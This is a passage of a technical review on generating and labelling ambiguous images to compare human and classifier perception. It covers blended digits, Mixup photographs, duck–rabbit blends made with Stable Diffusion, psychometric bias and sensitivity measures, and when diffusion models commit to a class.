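Six judgements per image are enough for averages over hundreds of images, but too few to tell whether one particular blend is ambiguous. If half of all readers see a 4 in an image, six judgements will include two to four votes for 4 only 78% of the time. Pavlovic and colleagues argue that about six labels per image are enough to improve a network's calibration, and their results support this. The experiments used only small networks and digits, and the mismatch may be specific to the way Mukhoti and colleagues made their labels.

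Pavlovic and colleagues considered AmbiGuess digits for the study but rejected them because most seemed to combine about half of one digit's pixels with half of another's and didn't look like naturally ambiguous handwriting. Weiss and colleagues had reviewed their own AmbiGuess digits more favourably. Both assessments come from researchers looking at the images, and there appears to be no published set of human labels for AmbiGuess that could settle the disagreement.

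The yes, no and unsure format would need an extra question to distinguish an ambiguous digit from two overlapping ones. If an image shows a 0 with a 7 drawn across it, an annotator can truthfully answer "yes" to both digits, although the image contains two digits rather than one that could be either. The extra question would ask whether a person could have written the figure as a single digit.

### Labels for blended photographs

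People's judgments of a blended image can differ from its intended label even when the blending method is very simple. In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) studied 2,070 Mixup blends of CIFAR-10 photographs. They told 81 participants which two classes each image contained and asked them to estimate the proportions and rate their confidence.

People typically judged an even blend to be close to even. Away from the middle, their answers followed an S-shaped curve, not the straight line that Mixup assumes. Average confidence was lowest for even blends, at 0.63, and rose to 0.79 when one photograph made up 90% of the image. Answers for a single image could be far from the typical result. People judged one even blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird, presumably because the bird's outline dominated.

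In a smaller experiment, eight participants saw 100 blends without being told which two classes each one combined. On average, they put 38.3% of the probability on classes that weren't in the blend. This figure is rough because only two people judged each image, the original CIFAR-10 photographs are blurry, and the method gives some probability to every class a participant hadn't ruled out. But it does show that people's judgments may depend a lot on knowing the two classes in advance, as researchers do when they check their own blends.

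Collins and colleagues then trained networks on ordinary photographs plus the 2,070 blends and compared the predictions with labels from about 50 people per photograph. The cross-entropy, for which lower is better, was 1.65 with Mixup's labels and 1.78 with the proportions people gave. People's labels did better than Mixup's only when the researchers also used people's confidence, by spreading a doubtful label over all ten classes, which lowered the cross-entropy to 1.48. Part of this gain may come from using softer labels of any kind. The researchers could have tested this by softening Mixup's labels by the same amount.

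### Digits made to divide opinion

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, tried to make digits that different people would read differently. They used a diffusion model trained on MNIST, which turns random noise into a digit in many small steps. At each step, they also changed the image slightly to bring the output of one or two classifiers closer to a target. With one classifier, the target was equal probabilities for two digits, such as 3 and 7. With two, the target was a high probability of 3 from one classifier and a high probability of 7 from the other.

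To filter out scrawls, the researchers first asked several hundred people whether generated images were digits. They trained a network to predict the share of "true" answers, then used it to guide the diffusion model and discard images with low scores. Other participants named the digit in about 20,000 of the remaining images. After attention checks, 116,715 answers from 246 people remained, or just under six per image.

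People almost all gave the same answer for about half of the images, with an entropy close to zero. Every image had been made to lie at one network's decision boundary or to make two networks disagree, so this is good evidence that classifiers are often uncertain about images that people find clear. People disagreed about many of the other images, which is evidence that this kind of search can also find ambiguous digits.

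Wei and colleagues count an image as a success if at least 80% of the answers name one of the two intended digits and each of those digits gets at least 10%. With six answers, a single vote for the less popular digit meets the 10% threshold. Even by this lenient standard, the success rate depended strongly on the pair of digits. It was above 35% for 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9, but below 3% for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8. A test set that covers all 45 pairs equally, as AmbiGuess tries to do, may therefore include pairs for which ambiguous images are very hard to make.

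Images on which two classifiers disagreed succeeded more often than images on which one classifier was undecided. This adds to the doubt about the disagreement filter behind Ambiguous-MNIST, because disagreement between networks may be a useful sign of ambiguity once another filter has removed the scrawls. The comparison isn't exact, because Wei and colleagues paired networks of different designs, while Ambiguous-MNIST used five LeNets.

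The experiment also shows that a network can learn to predict which images people disagree about. Before further training, the entropy of a small VGG network's predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.08 with the entropy of people's answers. After training on those answers, the correlation on validation data was 0.74. The first correlation was low partly because the researchers required many of the images to have an almost even split under some classifier, which left little variation in entropy. The correlation of 0.74 means that much of people's disagreement is predictable from the image and isn't just noise.

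Some of it also depends on who is looking. When Wei and colleagues trained the networks further on one participant's answers, accuracy at predicting that person's choices rose by about another five percentage points, and it improved for 241 of the 246 participants. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) extends the method to facial expressions, with 66 participants, and likewise proposes that people place the boundaries between categories differently. A group may therefore disagree about a digit that is clear to each of its members. Participants in the digit experiment could name only one digit per image, so their answers can't distinguish these digits from ones that everyone finds ambiguous.

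## Blending a duck and a rabbit with a text-to-image model

In the duck–rabbit drawing that Joseph Jastrow published in 1899, the same lines can be a duck's bill or a rabbit's ears. In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) used a text-to-image model to make pictures between a duck and a rabbit, then measured where people and classifiers switch from one answer to the other. This extends sampling between classes from digits to animals, but the blending takes place in the text prompt instead of the image code.

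### Blending the instruction

The pictures come from Stable Diffusion 1.5. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Olearo, Longari and colleagues, 2025) describes its three main parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, called a text embedding. This encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. A denoising network starts from random noise in the latent space of a VAE and removes the noise step by step, guided by the text embedding. The VAE's decoder then turns the result into an image.

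Ambiguous-MNIST and AmbiGuess decode a point between the codes of two classes in a single pass. Hu and colleagues instead average the embeddings of the prompts "a duck" and "a rabbit":

e(α) = (1 − α) e_duck + α e_rabbit.

The mixing level α is 0 for a pure duck prompt and 1 for a pure rabbit prompt. Stable Diffusion generates the image in 60 denoising steps guided by the blended instruction e(α), and it never averages the codes of a duck picture and a rabbit picture.

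The guidance scale w controls how strongly the model follows the instruction. At each step, the network predicts the noise once with the instruction and once without it, and the sampler uses

ε = ε_without + w (ε_with − ε_without).

With w = 1, this is the prediction with the instruction. Larger values of w exaggerate whatever the instruction changes. Hu and colleagues used five mixing levels (0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7) and six guidance scales (2.5, 5, 7.5, 10, 12.5 and 15). They generated 300 images, using ten random starting points for each of the 30 combinations.

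### One curve for people and classifiers

Nineteen people, after one exclusion, each judged all 300 images in random order. An image appeared for half a second, and the participant then had to choose "duck" or "rabbit". For each person and guidance scale, Hu and colleagues fitted a psychometric curve, which describes how the share of "rabbit" answers rises with the mixing level:

P(rabbit | α) = λ + (1 − 2λ) / (1 + exp(−β(α − PSE))).

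The PSE, or point of subjective equality, is the mixing level at which the person answers "rabbit" half of the time. The number β sets how steeply the curve rises. The asymptote parameter λ allows for occasional wrong answers even on clear images, by letting the curve level off a little above 0 and below 1. Two quantities summarise the curve:

- **Bias** is PSE − 0.5. A negative value means that the person switches to "rabbit" before the prompt is half rabbit.
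- **Sensitivity** is the slope of the curve at the PSE, (1 − 2λ)β/4. A high value means an abrupt switch.

The researchers also tested eight classifiers trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to the more recent ViT-B/16. ImageNet has no general class for ducks or rabbits, so they used two duck labels (drake and red-breasted merganser) and three rabbit labels (wood rabbit, hare and Angora). They averaged the softmax probabilities within each group and divided the rabbit average by the sum of both averages. The result was the probability that a random draw would label the image "rabbit". They simulated 19 participants per classifier, each with one draw per image.

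This procedure produces answers that can be fitted with the same type of curve as the human answers. But the 19 simulated participants are all one network with different random draws, not separate observers like the 19 people. A classifier's confidence interval therefore mainly reflects variation between draws, and adding simulated participants would narrow it without providing any more information about classifiers.

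A network's sensitivity also depends on its calibration. Temperature scaling, for example, can flatten its psychometric curve without changing its top label for any image. A steep curve may therefore come from overconfidence rather than a better ability to tell the animals apart.

### Where the answers switch

Every average bias was towards the rabbit, and at every guidance scale all eight classifiers were further from the midpoint than people were.

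| Guidance scale | Bias, people | Bias, eight classifiers | Sensitivity, people | Sensitivity, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | −0.006 | −0.073 to −0.138 | 3.94 | 5.11 |
| 5 | −0.022 | −0.069 to −0.111 | 6.20 | 6.89 |
| 7.5 | −0.020 | −0.045 to −0.101 | 6.37 | 7.92 |
| 10 | −0.031 | −0.059 to −0.090 | 6.35 | 8.39 |
| 12.5 | −0.011 | −0.045 to −0.074 | 6.08 | 9.05 |
| 15 | −0.015 | −0.036 to −0.070 | 6.79 | 8.63 |

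The human bias ranges from −0.006 to −0.031, and its confidence interval includes zero at guidance scales 2.5 and 12.5. The classifiers' biases range from −0.036 to −0.138. AlexNet had both the smallest and the largest of these, and its bias shrank the most as guidance increased.

A difference of a few hundredths in bias can change the typical answer, because the curves are steep. Take images at guidance 7.5 and mixing level 0.45, and ignore λ, so that β is four times the sensitivity. ResNet-50 has a bias of −0.081 and therefore a PSE of 0.419. Its β is 4 × 7.92 = 31.7, which gives

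P(rabbit) = 1 / (1 + exp(−31.7 × (0.45 − 0.419))) = 0.73.

For people, the PSE is 0.480 and β is 4 × 6.37 = 25.5, which gives

P(rabbit) = 1 / (1 + exp(−25.5 × (0.45 − 0.480))) = 0.32.

ResNet-50 mostly classifies images from the same blended prompt as rabbits, while people mostly see ducks. At ResNet-50's switching point of 0.419, people would answer "rabbit" only about 17% of the time. If the average describes the individual images, this would count against the classifier, by the earlier argument about boundaries that run outside the ambiguous band.

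The human curve also shows that few of the images are candidates for an ambiguous test set. At guidance 7.5, it rises from 12% "rabbit" at mixing level 0.4 to 62% at 0.5 and 96% at 0.6. Of the five levels in the experiment, only 0.5 is near an even split, and it accounts for 60 of the 300 images.

### Estimates outside their own intervals

In the duck–rabbit results, 43 of the 54 published sensitivity estimates lie outside their own 95% confidence intervals. For people at guidance 7.5, for example, the estimate is 6.37 and the interval runs from 4.38 to 5.90. All 43 are above their intervals, so random typing errors are an unlikely cause. The estimates and intervals probably come from different calculations. For instance, leaving the factor (1 − 2λ) out of the estimates but not the intervals would raise the estimates in this way.

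The conclusion of the worked case is the same whichever set of numbers is right. Using the middle of each interval as the sensitivity changes the shares to 69% for ResNet-50 and 35% for people. The claim that classifiers switch more abruptly than people is less well supported. At guidance 7.5, the intervals of five of the eight classifiers overlap the human one, although all eight lie higher. AlexNet was also less sensitive than people at the two highest guidance scales by either set of numbers.

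### Pure prompts and an elephant

A general difficulty with recognising generated animals can't fully explain why the classifiers switched early. As a control, Hu and colleagues generated 120 images from the pure prompts, ten of each animal at each guidance scale. Seven classifiers got all of them right, and AlexNet got 119. The control didn't test birds with unusual features, though, and a network that recognises every ordinary duck can still misclassify one with long ears.

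The researchers then repeated the experiment with 20 different people, using an elephant and a rabbit. The human bias ranged from −0.019 (towards the rabbit) to 0.026 (towards the elephant). The classifiers' biases ranged from −0.061 to 0.031, smaller than with the duck. AlexNet was biased towards the elephant at every guidance scale, while most of the other networks were usually biased towards the rabbit.

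Hu and colleagues conclude that people were again less biased than classifiers. This holds at most guidance scales but not at 2.5, where the human bias of 0.026 was larger than that of seven of the eight networks. The gap between people and classifiers depends on the pair of animals, and two pairs, both of which include a rabbit, are too few to establish a typical gap. The sensitivity estimates have the same problem as before, with 39 of 54 outside their intervals.

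### Two midpoints and two answers

A bias near zero means that the halfway point between two text embeddings happened to lie close to the point at which people's answers split evenly, not that people's judgements were more accurate. CLIP's training doesn't require these points to be close. Olearo and colleagues make the same point about blending by text embedding, and in their blends of a corgi and a duck, some mixing proportions gave images of almost only one animal. Hu and colleagues also warn that the midpoint of the embeddings need not be the perceptual midpoint. For making ambiguous test images, the human PSE is a more useful reference than the embedding midpoint, much as human labels were for digits.

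The classifiers' rabbit bias may come partly from how the researchers interpreted their outputs. A softmax over ImageNet gives 1,000 probabilities, and the two-way comparison uses only five of them. For example, a network might give a picture 0.92 for goose, which is a separate ImageNet class, a total of 0.06 for the three rabbit labels and a total of 0.02 for the two duck labels. The averages per label are 0.02 for rabbit and 0.01 for duck, so the picture counts as 67% rabbit even though the network gave goose a probability of 92%. If these networks often classify blended ducks as geese or other birds, the probability for duck will fall and the curve will shift towards rabbit. Hu and colleagues could test this by adding other waterbirds to the duck group, or by reporting the total probability of the five labels.

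Averaging within the groups has the opposite effect. It divides the rabbit total by three and the duck total by two, which lowers the odds of "rabbit" by a third compared with summing the probabilities. A network that gave the rabbit labels a total of 0.5 and the duck labels a total of 0.5 would count as 40% rabbit. The measured rabbit bias would have been larger with sums.

The human task also discards information, because participants must press one of two buttons even when an image mixes both animals. A creature with a duck's body and a rabbit's ears is a mixture, like a 0 with a 7 drawn across it, and not a single figure that can be seen in two ways. It is also unlike anything in ImageNet, so a classifier's answer may reflect unfamiliarity as much as ambiguity.

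### Does the sampler settle on one animal?

As with the averages for Mimicry's digits, an even split at the PSE could come from a mix of clear ducks and clear rabbits, with no ambiguous images. This is plausible because diffusion models generate an image gradually, and the kind of object is normally fixed at some stage of that process.

In the October 2026 preprint *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, Khilar measured when an image's class is settled in a model trained on CIFAR-10. He generated 320 images, pausing each at 12 noise levels. From every paused image, he restarted generation 12 times with fresh random noise, for 46,080 restarts in all, and a classifier labeled each result. The share of restarts that end in a given class estimates the *committor*, the probability that generation from that point will end in that class. An image counted as decided at a noise level if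 at least 11 of the 12 restarts matched its original class at that level and at every lower one.

Whether an image would show a vehicle or an animal was typically settled once the noise had fallen below 2.4, on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1. The exact class was settled later, below 1.1. *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes the same kind of transition in theory, after which a sample's path stays within one class.

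A toy example shows why a diffusion model can settle where a VAE decoder would blend. Suppose an "image" is a single number, equal to −1 for every duck and +1 for every rabbit, and both are equally common. The model sees x, which is this number plus normal noise with standard deviation σ. Bayes' rule gives

P(rabbit | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x/σ²)).

If the training penalises squared error, the best guess at the clean image is the average of the two possibilities weighted by their probabilities, or 2P − 1, where P is the probability of a rabbit. At σ = 2 and x = 0.4, P is 0.55 and the best guess is 0.10, close to halfway between the animals. At σ = 0.5 and the same x, P is 0.96 and the best guess is 0.92.

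A VAE decoder trained on squared error produces its image in one pass, and if a code could belong to either animal, the decoder's best output is also an average. The denoising network predicts a similar average at high noise, but the sampler takes only a small step towards it before the network makes a new prediction. A slight bias towards the rabbit tends to grow as the noise falls, and with a perfect model the final number is always −1 or +1.

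This argument assumes that the model is sampling from images that each show either a duck or a rabbit. That isn't obvious when the embedding is halfway between those of the two prompts, because no real caption has this embedding and so the training data don't determine the right image. The model should settle on one animal if the embedding acts like the prompt "a duck or a rabbit", but on a hybrid if it acts like "an animal with features of both". Khilar's study can't show which is right, because his model took no text prompts and his labelling classifier had to assign every finished image to one of ten classes, even if it showed a hybrid.

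### Evidence of real blends

Stable Diffusion often puts both concepts into one picture. Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, interpolated between the text embeddings of 1,000 random pairs of nouns and generated ten images per pair with version 1.4. They used CLIP to detect whether each image showed either noun. At the midpoint, each noun appeared in at least two images for 86% of the pairs. For 62% of all pairs, at least two images showed both nouns together. In the other 24%, both nouns appeared repeatedly but together in at most one image, as one would expect if the sampler often settled on one of them.

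The 62% overstates how often the method gives a hybrid, let alone an ambiguous image. Two images out of ten are enough for a pair to count, and a calf standing in a cave counts as a blend of "calf" and "cave". The detector also uses the same version of CLIP as Stable Diffusion's text encoder, so it may find traces of a noun that people would miss.

Hybrids are possible partly because a diffusion model settles some features earlier than others. Handke, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models*, measured this in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the version used for the duck–rabbit images. They compared the prompt "a wooden chair" with versions that added a detail, and estimated the remaining uncertainty at each noise level about which of the two prompts an image would match. The model settled blue walls or a black-and-white style early, and a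 window or a cat later. One of Olearo and colleagues' blending methods uses this order by switching prompts partway through the denoising. The early steps can give the picture a lion's shape, for example, and the later ones a cat's details. An averaged embedding might have a similar effect if the two animals dominate at different stages.

Handke and colleagues found that guidance also made most classes in an ImageNet model commit earlier, at least when they applied it throughout or over a suitable range of noise levels. If the same holds for blended prompts, it could explain why the curves of both people and classifiers became steeper between guidance scales 2.5 and 5, since a picture that leans towards one animal early has more steps to develop that animal's features. Neither study tested this.

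Diffusion models can also produce images between classes because they learn imperfectly. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3, and it occasionally generated numbers from the gaps. The correct direction of denoising changes abruptly between two clusters, but the network learned a smoother change, which can leave a sample in the gap. These samples became rarer when the researchers added training data or moved the clusters further apart. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) points out that such samples are not always errors, because researchers have also deliberately guided diffusion models towards combinations missing from the training data.

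The answers that Hu and colleagues already collected could be used to identify which of their images are ambiguous. Each image has up to 19 human answers, about three times as many as each relabelled MNIST digit. If people are equally likely to call a picture a duck or a rabbit, it should get between 5 and 14 "rabbit" answers out of 19 98% of the time, while a clear duck should get hardly any. Khilar's method could be applied to the blended prompts to find out when the outcome is settled. This would involve pausing the generation, restarting it several times and asking people whether each result shows a duck, a rabbit, a mixture of both or an animal they can't identify. If the restarts split between clear ducks and clear rabbits, it would mean that the sampler generates one animal or the other from a blended prompt instead of combining them.
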